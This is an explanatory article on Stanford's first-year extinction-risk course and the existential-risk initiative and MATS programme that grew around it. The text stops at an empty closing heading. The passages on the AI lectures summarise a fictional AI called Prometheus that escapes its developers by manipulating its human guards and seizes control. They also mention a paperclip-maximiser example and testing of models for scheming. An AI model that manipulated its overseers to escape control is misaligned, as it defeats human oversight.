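# Stanford's "Preventing Human Extinction" Course and the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

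## What the course teaches and who takes it

Preventing Human Extinction is a course for first-year undergraduates at Stanford. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist, and Paul Edwards, a historian of technology, first taught it in spring 2019. The ten-week course covered four ways humanity might wipe itself out or come close: pandemics, nuclear war, environmental breakdown and artificial intelligence. A year later the two professors became directors of the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI), which supports student research on the same dangers.

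An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which civilisation could not recover. The philosopher Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines the term slightly more broadly, to include anything that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of worldwide disaster, whether or not it threatens extinction. These terms have been used loosely around the course. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020) applied "global catastrophic risk" only to dangers that could end civilisation or the species. COVID-19, which had sent most students home that spring, did not fit that description. Luby told the newspaper that the worst cases in the course, short of extinction, were those where people lost their science and art and mostly could no longer read, with no hope of recovery.

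AI safety is work to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI alignment is the part of it that tries to make them pursue the goals people intend. Much of the money and many of the recruits for this work have come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good and urges people to choose careers accordingly. Its members use "field-building" to mean increasing the number and skill of people in a field, as opposed to doing its research, and "pipeline" to mean the steps that take a student from first hearing of a problem to working on it. Kuhan Jeyapragasan led the student group Stanford EA and later ran SERI's programmes. In a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, an EA careers organisation, he said that students who want to become software engineers can find standard books, interview practice and internships, while those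 worried about existential risk have far less to guide them.

Luby and Edwards's class is an ordinary course for credit. It is separate from Stanford EA and began a year before SERI.

### Two professors and an email

Luby grew up in Omaha, Nebraska, the site of an air command base that he considered particularly vulnerable to Soviet missiles, according to The Stanford Daily's *THINK 65 examines paths to human extinction* (2020). He went into medicine, and in Stanford News' *Stanford course on human extinction and cognitive biases strikes a chord* (2020) he attributed his choice of infectious disease and public health to years of wrestling with existential risk. He argued for a class because Stanford trains future leaders and should tell them to take these dangers seriously. In a 2019 talk summarised in Stanford University's *What's likely to cause human extinction*, he also argued that governments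 are short-sighted, non-governmental organisations lack resources and companies have no incentive to protect humanity, while universities bring together many kinds of expertise and many young people.

Edwards approached extinction through the study of nuclear war and climate change. His first book, *The Closed World* (1996), traced how computers and Cold War strategy shaped each other, and his second, *A Vast Machine* (2010), was a history of climate models. *Dr. Paul Edwards Awarded 2025 J.D. Bernal Prize* describes both books. It was published by Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC), where Edwards held a research post. He taught at Stanford in the 1990s, left for the University of Michigan in 1999 and, according to CISAC's *Paul N. Edwards*, returned in 2017.

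Stanford had just hired Edwards, who was still in Ann Arbor, when Luby wrote to ask whether he wanted to teach a course on preventing human extinction. Edwards knew nothing about Luby. He told The Stanford Daily that he said yes immediately.

The Stanford Daily dates the email to summer 2017, which fits Edwards's move. A Washington Post story that the Anchorage Daily News reprinted in July 2023 says Edwards joined in 2018 to help develop the class. Both can be right, since the two had to write a syllabus before the first lecture in spring 2019.

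### The syllabus

The course began as THINK 65, one of the classes students could choose to meet Thinking Matters, a requirement for all first-years. The syllabus for its second year, Edwards and Luby's *Preventing Human Extinction* (2020), is the fullest record of how it ran. Students earned four units of credit for two fifty-minute lectures and two discussion sections a week, all held over Zoom that spring. Five teaching fellows ran seven sections, so a class of 100 meant about fourteen students in each.

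Lecture attendance counted for 10 per cent of the grade, with a short quiz after every lecture. Attendance and participation in section counted for 30 per cent, and written work for the remaining 60. The written work was a term-long project in which each student researched a single threat. Students submitted an annotated bibliography in late April, an essay on "pathway + obstacles" in May, then a revision memo and outline, and a final paper in June. They also reviewed one another's drafts. The Stanford Daily mentions one student who worked on a nuclear war between India and Pakistan and another who worked on extinction caused by a misaligned AI system.

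The schedule had nineteen lectures.

| Subject | Lectures | Lecturer |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction; "wicked problems" | 2 | Both; Edwards |
| Pandemics, natural and engineered | 2 | Luby |
| Nuclear war and arms control | 2 | Edwards |
| Planetary boundaries and climate change | 2 | Edwards |
| Artificial intelligence | 2 | Luby |
| Cognitive bias; forecasting | 2 | Luby; both |
| Complex systems; "silver buckshot" | 2 | Edwards |
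| Whether extinction matters; making problems tractable | 2 | Luby |
| Resilience against several threats at once | 1 | Both |
| Fiction | 1 | Michaela Bronstein |
| Personal pathways | 1 | Both |

Eight of the nineteen dealt with particular hazards. Luby began the pandemic material with the 1918 influenza, then turned to synthetic biology. The reading on that topic included a *Science* report on Canadian researchers who had rebuilt an extinct poxvirus for $100,000 from mail-order DNA. Both instructors thought an engineered disease was more likely to be an existential threat than a natural one, and the second lecture was about how anyone could counter dangers that are cheap and widely available.

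On nuclear war, Edwards taught the history of deterrence alongside the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, even though both would gain from cooperating. He also covered nuclear winter, the cooling that would follow if smoke from burning cities blocked out sunlight. Students read an entire timeline of accidental near-misses. The second lecture turned to treaties and whether deterrence will always work.

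The environmental lectures covered the planet's limits for climate, fresh water, phosphorus and ocean acidity, and then why it has been hard to keep people within them through law and international agreements.

The course gave AI two lectures, as it did each of the other hazards. For the first, Luby assigned the journalist Kelsey Piper's article on autonomous weapons and an essay by Elsa Kania on China's ambitions in AI and what they might mean for democracy. Both readings concern what people do to other people with AI. The lecture also covered whether an AI can have goals and how general AI might lead to a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. The second lecture was entirely about superintelligence, including the worry that people would have little opportunity to learn from experience with one.

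The reading on AI came from one of the course's two required books, *Life 3.0* (2017), by the physicist Max Tegmark. In the prelude, a company team secretly builds a superhuman AI called Prometheus and uses it to gain control of the world. Luby assigned two parts of a later chapter in which Tegmark considers how Prometheus might break free of the team. A first-year could learn the takeover argument from this reading, but would have had little idea what alignment researchers do, because the list included no technical work on alignment.

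### Thinking about it, and doing something

The other eleven lectures covered how people think about such dangers and what they can do about them. From the first week, Edwards used the term "wicked problem" to mean one with no easy or permanent solution. In his lecture on cognitive bias, Luby attributed people's failure to take extinction more seriously to optimism, a preference for the short term, and availability bias. Availability bias is the tendency to give more weight to whatever comes readily to mind, so people may underweight a danger like nuclear winter, which nobody remembers.

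The course also used fiction. Luby told Stanford News that academic prose does not help people much in imagining eight degrees of warming, and that a story can counter availability bias. Students read Ray Bradbury's "There Will Come Soft Rains" in the nuclear unit. In the last week Bronstein, a literary scholar, lectured on how narrative makes people think about the unthinkable, with stories by Lydia Millet, David Mitchell and Margaret Atwood.

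The instructors used the term "silver buckshot" for the idea that a problem with many causes needs many partial interventions at once. They contrasted it with the silver bullet, with which a lone hero ends the danger in one shot. Edwards connected the idea to path dependence, the way early choices narrow later ones, and had students look for levers that are "easy to pull, hard to reverse". He used the pandemic as an example, writing to The Stanford Daily that voluntary changes in behaviour were cutting global carbon dioxide emissions by only 5 to 8 per cent. He concluded that the necessary cuts would have to come from changes in infrastructure.

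One lecture was about whether it matters if humans go extinct sooner rather than later. The readings included work by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, who argues that much of what people value depends on the expectation that others will live after them, and Jason Matheny's 2007 paper on reducing the risk of human extinction. Matheny argues that so many people could live in the future that even a small cut in the risk may be cost-effective. His paper is probably the reading closest to how effective altruists reason.

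Only the last lecture, two days before the final paper was due, covered what students might personally do about extinction threats. Edwards and Luby called it "Personal pathways" and set no reading. The schedule describes it only as "Many potential pathways" and "Matters for creative choice", which is thin career advice. If the course led students to work on these threats, the term-long project seems a likelier cause than the closing lecture, because each student spent most of a quarter on one threat.

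### Who enrols

Luby and Edwards expected about 40 students in 2019 and were surprised to get almost 100, Stanford News reported. About 100 enrolled in 2020 as well. Jeyapragasan, then SERI's only full-time employee, told 80,000 Hours in 2022 that he believed the class had been the largest in Thinking Matters "for at least the past two years". He gave no figures and did not know about the current year. His claim is plausible but based only on his recollection.

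Every first-year had to take something from the list, and the numbers measure how the course compared with the other options. It had what Jeyapragasan called "a very provocative title", and it satisfied both Stanford's Scientific Method and Analysis requirement and its Social Inquiry requirement, so even a student with no particular interest in human extinction had good reasons to pick it. One student who took it in 2020 told Stanford News that he had not expected a class about threats to human existence to be among the most impactful of his first year.

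Other students seem to have been thinking about the subject before they enrolled. Edwards noticed early on that some were preoccupied with superhuman AI, a topic he had not expected them to raise, and at least a few had probably encountered it outside his class. It is not known how many students were already committed to the field and how many were just curious. This matters for any claim about recruitment, because committed students might well have found the field without the course, and 100 enrolments could include very few people who entered the field because of it.

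### Where the instructors part on AI

Edwards had thought young people would worry about surveillance, misinformation and weapons that pick and kill their own targets, problems he called "ultraserious" in the 2023 Anchorage Daily News story. He dismissed the idea that an AI could take over enough computers to end humanity as "not happening," saying that too many humans were in the loop and would be for 20 or 30 years. He also disliked how the argument circulated. Online forums produced readable work, and writers there revised it in response to comments, but the process left out expert review and therefore, in his view, the academic world.

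In his 2019 talk, before ChatGPT was released, Luby said that AI need only become competent, not evil, to threaten humanity. He used the standard example of a machine with the goal of making paperclips that, indifferent to human survival, converts all living matter into them. By 2023 he had changed the order of his AI lessons so that students would see the risks as imminent. The Post's reporter wrote that Luby "seems to find" the takeover arguments persuasive. Luby himself said that nobody has to "drink the EA Kool-Aid" to have genuine concerns.

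Luby and Edwards are partly answering different questions. Luby uses the paperclip machine to explain why a system might do terrible harm without malice, while Edwards doubted that such a system would have the means. The reading Luby assigned offers a reply to that doubt. In it, Tegmark imagines Prometheus escaping by manipulating the people who guard it, so having humans in the loop is no protection. Whether real systems could do this is an empirical question, and Edwards made his forecast of 20 or 30 years in July 2023, eight months after ChatGPT came out.

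People quoted in the same story also disagreed about priorities. Timnit Gebru, who formerly co-led Google's Ethical AI team, argued that talk of rogue AI draws attention away from harms already happening, such as racist algorithms in mortgage lending. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy, SERI's main early funder, responded that both kinds of harm arise because AI systems do not behave as their programmers intended. Edwards sympathized more with Gebru. He still ranked climate change above rogue AI, though ChatGPT had persuaded him that there should be room for work on AI safety.

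Outside descriptions of the course's AI threat vary in the same way, and the syllabus is broad enough to include them all. In 2020, Stanford News listed the course's fourth threat as "malevolent uses" of AI, which implies deliberate misuse by people, while The Stanford Daily wrote of "uncontrollable" AI in May and "misaligned" AI in June.

Neither man appears to have publicly restated or revised his position in 2025 or 2026. The closest thing to recent evidence on Luby is two institutional web pages, neither of which states his own views. Luby Lab's *Existential Risks* lists several 2024 publications on AI, including one on the risk that language models would escalate military crises, but the lab's summary of existential threats names nuclear war, pandemics, bioterrorism and climate change and omits AI. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative devoted its 2026 symposium to emerging technologies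 and listed AI first among the risks for discussion.

### The course today

Edwards has left Stanford. *The Wire* (2025), the newsletter of Stanford's Program in Science, Technology, and Society (STS), announced in November 2025 that he was retiring from the university and from the programme's directorship to take a post at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg. The class continues as COLLEGE 107, under the first-year programme that succeeded Thinking Matters. *Catastrophic Risks and Solutions (CRS)*, the course list for an STS concentration, includes it as a core course for spring 2027, on Mondays and Wednesdays, still for four units, with Luby as the only instructor. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* is out of date in still naming both men as teachers.

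It is harder to tell how the AI lectures have changed since Luby reordered them. The current course description does not mention AI, but neither did the 2020 description, and that year's schedule included two lectures on AI. The newer description adds political and economic barriers to the psychological and social ones, and drops role-playing from the list of activities.

Students who want more on AI can now take other classes. Edwards said in 2023 that a postdoctoral fellow would soon teach a class on alignment, and that it would be "a regular Stanford class", taught by neither students nor outside experts. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative lists two courses by Max Lamparth. His Introduction to AI Safety covers robustness and interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model). Some background in machine learning is preferred but not required. His other course, on AI governance,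 is open to students from any field.

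## How the course led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative

Luby traced SERI back to the unexpected interest in the first class, in spring 2019. A year later, he told The Stanford Daily that someone from effective altruism, "maybe Kuhan", had contacted the two professors, and that Open Philanthropy had contacted him. He said those conversations led to the idea of helping students who took global catastrophic risk seriously to build their skills.

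Kuhan Jeyapragasan was becoming a paid organiser at the time. He had come to Stanford as a pre-medical student and found effective altruism by searching Google for the most impactful careers. He went to a few Stanford EA meetings but felt out of place, and didn't get more involved for about three years. He told 80,000 Hours that in 2019 he got into a retreat for group organisers only because another member could not go. There he learned that the Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the retreat, also paid people to run local groups. He applied, giving up a planned teaching assistantship, and won a grant for 20 hours of work a week. The centre approved the grant around April 2019, about when the first class began, so the course is very unlikely to have influenced the decision. The grant started that September.

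### From a grant to an initiative

In December 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a $250,000 grant to Stanford University. According to Open Philanthropy's *Stanford University*, the money was for student education about global catastrophic risks. Luby and Edwards, "who together teach the course", planned to use it to expand their activities, including student research and a speaker series. Open Philanthropy added that both men were fellows at CISAC, which it had already supported. The description does not mention SERI or Stanford EA.

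Stanford launched SERI five months later, on 15 May 2020, while the second class was meeting on Zoom. The Freeman Spogli Institute for International Studies hosted it, and The Stanford Daily listed CISAC, Stanford Global Health, the STS programme and the local effective altruism community as partners. By 1 June about 20 undergraduates belonged to it. Some had taken THINK 65 and some were members of Stanford EA, but The Stanford Daily did not report how many were in each group or in both.

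The students' first job was to design a summer research programme. Open Philanthropy was to fund 10 to 20 projects, each with a $7,500 stipend, for a total of $75,000 to $150,000. If that money came from the December grant, it used between 30 and 60 per cent of it.

Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* records a January 2021 award of $1.5 million over two years, six times the size of the first grant. (Good Ventures is a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.) This grant went to SERI itself, but Open Philanthropy again described Luby and Edwards as the teachers of Preventing Human Extinction. The list of uses had grown to include student fellowships, career development and faculty support. The mention of career development is relevant to the question of recruitment because the first grant's stated purpose was only to educate students.

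### The smaller funders

EA Forum's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative*, a wiki entry with figures as of June 2022, lists two further funders: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which gave $125,000, and Effective Altruism Funds, which gave $60,000. Both figures match the funders' own pages. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2020-H2 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2020) attributes the first sum to two donors rather than to the fund itself, with $69,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and $56,000 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, both for general support. Six advisers had estimated the value of giving more to each applicant, and the process favoured projects that at least one of them was excited about over projects they all mildly liked. The announcement warned that some of the grants might still fall through.

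The $60,000 came from the Long-Term Future Fund, part of Effective Altruism Funds. It went through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a separate organisation that helps university groups pay for things their universities tend not to fund. In Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021), the guest manager Ozzie Gooen listed the intended uses: stipends, seed grants for graduate students, a spring conference, future Stanford courses on existential risk and some of BERI's own costs. Gooen called the grant "a fairly easy bet", citing the Stanford EA community's past success, glowing reviews from people close to it, and SERI's activity and senior mentors. He quoted a description of SERI's programmes that included the class, but did not give the class as a reason for the grant.

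Gooen also explained that SERI needed $60,000 more, despite already having Open Philanthropy's backing, because Open Philanthropy and BERI both wanted it to have a wider range of funders. He worried that his fund would defeat this purpose if it deferred to Open Philanthropy's judgement. His worry had some basis, since the people involved overlapped. The fund's chair, Asya Bergal, worked at Open Philanthropy, and another of its regular managers, Oliver Habryka, had been one of the six advisers in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's round. The support of three funders is therefore weaker evidence of SERI's promise than three independent decisions would have been.

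Open Philanthropy recommended another $210,000 in May 2021, which Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* records as stipends for SERI's summer fellows. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* describes a later gift of $630,000 for general support. All these sums together come to about $2.8 million, 93 per cent of it from Open Philanthropy. The description of the $630,000 gift, which the foundation filed under growing the community of people who work on global catastrophic risk, does not mention the course. The omission may mean little, since the description is only two sentences long, but by then SERI could also be judged on its own record.

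### What each party brought

Luby and Edwards gave SERI its place in the university. Edwards directed the STS programme, and both men's posts at CISAC connected SERI to a research centre already known in government. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving, recommended SERI to donors partly for this reason. Founders Pledge's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* noted that Condoleezza Rice, a former US secretary of state, began her career with a CISAC fellowship, and that a recent co-director of the centre had become an under secretary of defense. It argued that CISAC and Stanford gave the young initiative credibility and the ability to bring important people together.

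Edwards, one of SERI's two directors, did not have a tenured position at Stanford and plainly depended on outside money to stay in his job. Grants and gifts supported his work, and Founders Pledge told donors that $100,000 a year would cover part of his salary. It is not clear whether any of Open Philanthropy's "faculty support" went to him. CISAC was looking for another $100,000 or so a year for a postdoctoral fellow, who would do research and teach one or two undergraduate courses.

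Stanford EA supplied most of the labour. Jeyapragasan helped design SERI and led some of the work on the summer programme while finishing his master's degree. He has said that Stanford EA members started and ran most of SERI's programming. He was describing his own team, but his account fits the other known facts. The professors had other jobs, and two years after the launch Jeyapragasan was still SERI's only full-time employee.

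### Who founded it

The Stanford Daily wrote in June 2020 that SERI "came out of THINK 65". Founders Pledge likewise wrote that SERI grew out of the two directors' collaboration on the class, and did not mention Stanford EA. Founders Pledge had drawn on Open Philanthropy's research and had been in touch with CISAC, so its account may have come from the funder and the centre.

Stanford EA's *Meet the Team* gives a different account, saying that "Kuhan and Stanford EA members founded" SERI, without crediting the professors. The page is promotional and unfinished, with several entries still headed "Alumni Name" or "Mentor Name", and is poor evidence for anything beyond how the group likes to present its past. Jeyapragasan himself counted getting SERI off the ground among his team's achievements, but said it would have been impossible without the faculty directors and Open Philanthropy's support.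 CISAC's *Student Opportunities* calls the initiative a collaboration between faculty and students.

Jeyapragasan's role was disputed from the first week. Two days after publishing its story on the launch, The Stanford Daily corrected it to say that he had designed SERI with others and that he "did not link Luby and Edwards to Open Philanthropy funding". The correction is consistent with Luby's recollection that the foundation approached him. There is no record of how Open Philanthropy had heard about the class.

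These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because "founded" can mean having the idea, lending a name, providing money, or doing the work. A better way to judge each contribution is to ask what would have been left without it.

Without the course, Luby and Edwards would probably not have worked together. They had never met when Luby proposed it, and they later directed SERI together. There would also have been no existing work for Open Philanthropy's first grant to expand. The order of events is good evidence that the course led to SERI, since the class came first, then a grant to its teachers, and then the initiative.

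The wording of the grant descriptions is weaker evidence than it looks. Staff at Stanford reviewed the first description before publication and staff at SERI reviewed the second, so both are agreed public statements, and a grant for student education would naturally mention what the recipients already taught. Open Philanthropy had also funded CISAC before, and might have found another way to support students there. An organiser like Jeyapragasan did not strictly need a course either. Stanford EA credits him with later setting up AI safety programmes at MIT and Harvard, where Luby and Edwards did not teach, although by then he had SERI's example.

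Without Stanford EA, the professors would still have had $250,000 and a plan for student research and speakers, and they could have carried out a modest version of it. It is much harder to see who else would have designed a summer programme within months and kept adding to it, and the Long-Term Future Fund would have lost one of its main reasons to give. Chance played a large part, since Jeyapragasan became a paid organiser only after another student could not go to a retreat.

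Without Open Philanthropy, the students could still have held talks and reading groups, which cost little, but they could not have offered stipends on a similar scale. The other funders joined after the launch and gave about $185,000 in total. At least one of them contributed partly because Open Philanthropy wanted other funders to take part.

Saying that the course founded SERI therefore overstates its role. Stanford would quite likely have had some student programme on existential risk by 2021 anyway, given a newly paid organiser and a foundation looking for such programmes to fund. But without the class, it is hard to imagine an initiative at CISAC led by two established scholars with seven-figure funding.

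### The other offshoot

The class also led to Catastrophic Risks and Solutions, a new concentration in the STS major. The Stanford Daily called it a spin-off from THINK 65. Edwards was well placed to create it because he directed STS, and it didn't require support from a foundation or a student movement. By April 2021, Stanford listed it as one of seven areas in which STS students could specialise.

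Its scope is much wider than the course's. Edwards told the newspaper that students could work on dangers to large numbers of people that didn't threaten extinction or the whole world, such as a major Bay Area earthquake or a campaign of genocide. The current definition from Stanford's Program in Science, Technology, and Society covers threats to anything from large cities, regions and ethnic groups to humanity itself. Its examples include famine, asteroid impacts and "uncontrolled or hostile artificial intelligence".

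Students choose one or more of these risks and plan at least twelve courses around them, totalling at least 50 units. For a Bachelor of Arts, eight of the courses are social or cultural and four are technical, and for a Bachelor of Science the numbers are reversed. Three must come from a core list. Luby's class is on the list but is optional, so a student could specialise in earthquakes without taking it.

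SERI, which began with one class, had hoped from the start to tie its activities to the concentration, and to some extent it did. By autumn 2022, according to Stanford STS's *Alumni Newsletter* (2022), the programme and SERI were jointly hosting postdoctoral fellows and visiting scholars, who taught STS courses on reducing existential risk, did their own research and helped with SERI's events. One of them was Trond Undheim, a futurist and podcaster who had worked with MIT and the European Union.

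It is unclear how many students have chosen the Catastrophic Risks and Solutions concentration. Stanford STS's *Alumni Newsletter* reports that one of them, Bella Raja, won the programme's 2024 award for the highest grade average among its Bachelor of Arts graduates.

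## What SERI offered students after the course

SERI started a summer research fellowship, and one of the main reasons was the lack of concrete next steps that Jeyapragasan had complained about. He told 80,000 Hours that he wanted students worried about existential risk to be able to try research, get advice from more experienced people and work alongside peers, because changing direction is less daunting with friends.

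### The summer fellowship

The first round of fellowships, in 2020, was open only to Stanford students. Fellows received a $7,500 stipend for ten weeks of full-time research. Applicants had to find their own mentor and write a proposal, which favoured people who already had an idea and could persuade someone to supervise it. Students from the 2019 class could have built on their term projects, but those in the 2020 class were still writing theirs when the applications came in.

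Jeyapragasan told The Stanford Daily that he was amazed by scores of detailed applications on subjects such as nuclear policy, bioengineering and especially climate change. The newspaper added that accepting them all would cost millions of dollars. At $7,500 each, even two million dollars would pay for more than 260 projects, so either "scores" was too low or "millions" was too high. Students who were not accepted could still do part-time projects or attend SERI's talks.

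In 2021 SERI opened the fellowship to applicants worldwide and ran it online. *Summer research internship Stanford existential risks* (2021), the post that advertised it, explained that junior researchers had few other options that summer. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, then one of the main centres for research on existential risk, was not running its own summer fellowship, and its staff helped with SERI's instead. About 70 people took part. The $210,000 that Good Ventures recorded for stipends would have covered only 28 of them at the 2020 rate, so SERI must have had other money or paid some fellows less.

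Students' projects covered a wide range of subjects. Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Summer 2021 Undergraduate Research Fellowship* includes a model of a global outbreak of a hypothetical H5N1 bird flu that spreads between people, and a study of how to put together a balanced diet if something suddenly cut off much of the world's sunlight. Another project was about nationalism, the media and nuclear risk in India. Some were about AI, including one on China's AI policy and a technical one on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers people's goals from their behaviour. The technical project dealt with several agents that don't act optimally. SERI chose which projects to feature, so they may be better than the typical one, but they are far more specialised than anything on the first-year syllabus.

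The fellowship had become competitive by 2022, when about 325 people applied and SERI accepted 33, about a third of whom took part in person. Applicants no longer needed a proposal. They answered short questions and had an interview, and SERI's staff then found a mentor for each fellow. In a survey that summer by SERI and two similar fellowships, in Cambridge and Switzerland, nearly every SERI fellow who responded claimed less than half the credit for their project idea. The fellowship had begun two years earlier by funding students' own proposals. It now gave them a mentor and often much of the topic, which was closer to what Jeyapragasan thought they lacked.

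Much of the purpose of the fellowships was to provide contacts and peers, and remote fellows gained fewer of both. Across the three fellowships, they finished with about four people they would feel comfortable asking for career help, compared with about ten for fellows who had spent at least some of the time together. Remote fellows also expected to stay in touch with about two other fellows, compared with about five for the rest. Only 50 of the 78 fellows completed the final survey, and people who choose to work remotely may differ in other ways, but the gap is large.

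### Programmes for anyone with a computer

The pandemic had already led Stanford EA to open its programmes to everyone, since Jeyapragasan and his fellow organisers had to run them online anyway. Their introductory programme on effective altruism drew people from Brazil, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, and had 300 participants in one term. Hundreds of newcomers also attended the organisers' reading groups on *The Precipice*. These programmes were mostly Stanford EA's, not SERI's, though many of the same students worked on both.

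SERI held its own large event, an online conference on existential risk, in April 2021. More than 1,000 people from over 50 countries attended. The conference offered talks, workshops and a platform for messaging other attendees and arranging meetings. SERI also sent copies of *The Precipice* to people who wanted one. About 200 students had finished Luby and Edwards's class by then. Even if all of them had attended, they would have made up at most a fifth of the audience, and the real share was surely much smaller. The size of SERI's later programmes therefore doesn't show how many people joined them from the class.

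Jeyapragasan said the conference was a big part of the inspiration for the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative, one of the two groups that later joined SERI's survey. He was talking about his own event, but the timing fits his account, since the Cambridge initiative was active by that September. The next summer its fellowship attracted about 650 applications, twice as many as SERI's. He also said discussions at the conference led to a series of talks on careers in US policy.

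SERI members also helped run AGI Safety Fundamentals and develop its curriculum. Cambridge's effective altruism group offered this online programme, which introduces people to the main ideas in technical AI safety. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that could do most of what people can.) SERI organisers helped create a companion programme on AI governance. The technical programme became the main source of recruits for the most successful project to start under SERI's name.

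### MATS

In late 2021 SERI began a trial of the ML (machine learning) Alignment Theory Scholars programme, or MATS. Its organisers asked discussion leaders in the Cambridge programme to suggest promising participants, then interviewed the people they suggested. Those who got in were paid to work ten hours a week for six weeks under Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher and at first the only mentor. Each wrote a clearer, longer version of an existing piece of alignment research, usually a forum post. Hubinger used the results to decide who would go on to two months of original research. The organisers wanted to help people get from finishing a reading group to working on alignment as a job. The summer fellowship addressed the same gap, but for people who were less far along.

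The second round, in summer 2022, had six mentors. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* (2022) describes the ideal applicant as someone who knew as much as a person who had completed the Cambridge programme, had done technical research and strongly wanted a career in alignment. Scholars spent four weeks reading part-time and two weeks on a trial project with a mentor. If the trial went well, they moved to Berkeley for eight weeks of full-time research. They could earn $22,000 in all, about three times SERI's summer stipend, and the programme also covered their housing.

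The organisers believed that many potential alignment researchers had the talent but were held back because they didn't know any mentors, had nobody to discuss research with, or couldn't take the risk. More money and a shared office could help, but mentors' time was harder to find. The organisers wrote that they would rather risk rejecting a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

MATS probably separated from SERI gradually, and the exact date is unclear. Longterm Wiki, which compiles information from other sources, says MATS was independent by summer 2023. But Open Philanthropy described its grant for that summer's fourth cohort as support for SERI's programme, and the organisers were still advertising jobs at "SERI MATS" in June. By October 2024 their advertisements had dropped "SERI".

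MATS is now a nonprofit with cohorts in Berkeley and London. Its name now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, and its scope has also widened. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* (2026) announced a move to three cohorts a year and new tracks in biosecurity and in founding organisations. *Applying to MATS* gives a total of more than 500 researchers since late 2021. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and about 120 got offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS admissions.

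MATS most recently reported that 75 per cent of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. It also counts more than 215 research publications. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* had earlier reported that about 80 per cent of alumni worked in AI safety or security and that around 10 per cent had co-founded AI safety start-ups, including Apollo Research, which tests AI models for signs of scheming. The drop may not mean much, because the newer figure includes more recent alumni and the two describe the work differently.

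MATS does not explain how it arrived at the 75 per cent, but an older figure is easier to check. Richards reported that in a 2024 survey of the first four cohorts, 78 per cent of respondents were working on alignment, including 29 per cent who were working independently. Only 46 per cent of alumni had responded. If none of the others worked on alignment, the true share would be about 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it would be about 90. It is probably nearer the top of that range, since people who have spent months training for a field tend to try to work in it, but those who left the field may have been less likely to respond. The unsigned analysis raises the same problem with a 2025 survey, which had 123 respondents, and recommends treating the survey's results as an upper bound on MATS's impact.

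Almost none of this can be traced to a first-year class at Stanford. MATS found its first scholars through an online programme in Cambridge. It then looked for people with research experience, which few students have at the end of their first year, and the class assigned no technical work on alignment. None of the alumni figures shows how many people took the class. Some of the 500 may have been Luby and Edwards's students, but they would have needed a good deal of other training before joining MATS. The class has a stronger connection to MATS through SERI, which it helped bring about and under which MATS started. But Open Philanthropy provided the money and most of the mentors came from outside Stanford, so the organisers might well have found another host.

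### AI safety on campus

Most Stanford undergraduates could not have got into MATS, but from 2022 they had a student group, Stanford AI Alignment. SERI was two years older and had helped make existential risk a familiar subject on campus. The group was not a SERI programme, however, and it is unclear whether SERI gave it any money or advice.

SERI was much more directly involved in Stanford's new AI courses. Founders Pledge had told donors that SERI wanted to support teaching on unaligned AI and on threats from synthetic biology. In 2022 Jeyapragasan said that SERI had just finished a round of postdoctoral hiring. Max Lamparth, who taught the courses on AI safety and AI governance, was a SERI postdoc. His safety course was a more realistic next step than MATS for a student who left Luby's class wanting to know what alignment researchers do.

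### What SERI does now

Since then, SERI has become more like an ordinary academic programme. One of its main research interests has been cascading risk, in which one disaster sets off others, as when a war disrupts harvests and the resulting famine brings down governments. According to Futurized's *Stanford Episodes*, SERI scholar Trond Undheim introduced the initiative's Stanford Cascading Risk Study on his own podcast in February 2023. SERI titled the proceedings of its 2023 conference *Intersections, Reinforcements, Cascades*, and its website lists related projects on extinction scenarios for 2075 and a "Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040". This work continues a theme of Edwards's lectures on complex systems.

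The 2025 symposium kept the theme. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative described the event's subject as risks that emerge where complex global challenges meet the policies meant to reduce them. The symposium was a free one-day event at Stanford in April, with room for 180 people and a live stream.

The next symposium, on 3 April 2026, filled all its in-person places. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, gave the first talk. Later sessions included two on AI, one about geopolitics and one about AI's effects on society, and two on defence against biological threats. SERI's programme also had sessions on weapons of mass destruction and on energy and the environment, and listed Luby among the closing speakers. Nearly all the speakers were established experts from universities, think tanks, government laboratories and companies. Students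 could present posters during the lunch hour, when student clubs also had tables. *2026 Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) Symposium*, an invitation to the event, described the posters as the first opportunity to see student research there.

The summer fellowship appears to have continued, but only for Stanford students. The 2025 call, Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *SERI Summer Fellowship*, offered ten weeks of full-time research with a mentor and described the fellowship as "currently only open to Stanford students". The 2026 call, CISAC's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative Summer Fellowship*, required fellows to work on campus and raised the stipend to $8,000, only $500 more than in 2020. Fellows would receive weekly advice from a mentor, have seminars with researchers and a social programme, and produce a poster and a presentation. The application site showed 164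 active applications after the deadline, though some may have been unfinished drafts. SERI was evidently still planning to run the fellowship, but a call for applications does not prove that it went ahead.

First-years are eligible for the fellowship, but the dates make it difficult for the fellowship to follow directly from the class, as it once did. Applications for summer 2026 closed in March, and the class is listed for spring quarter in 2027, as it was in its first two years. On that timetable, a student who first becomes interested in existential risk in Luby's lectures has to wait more than a year for a place.

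## What is known about how many students were recruited

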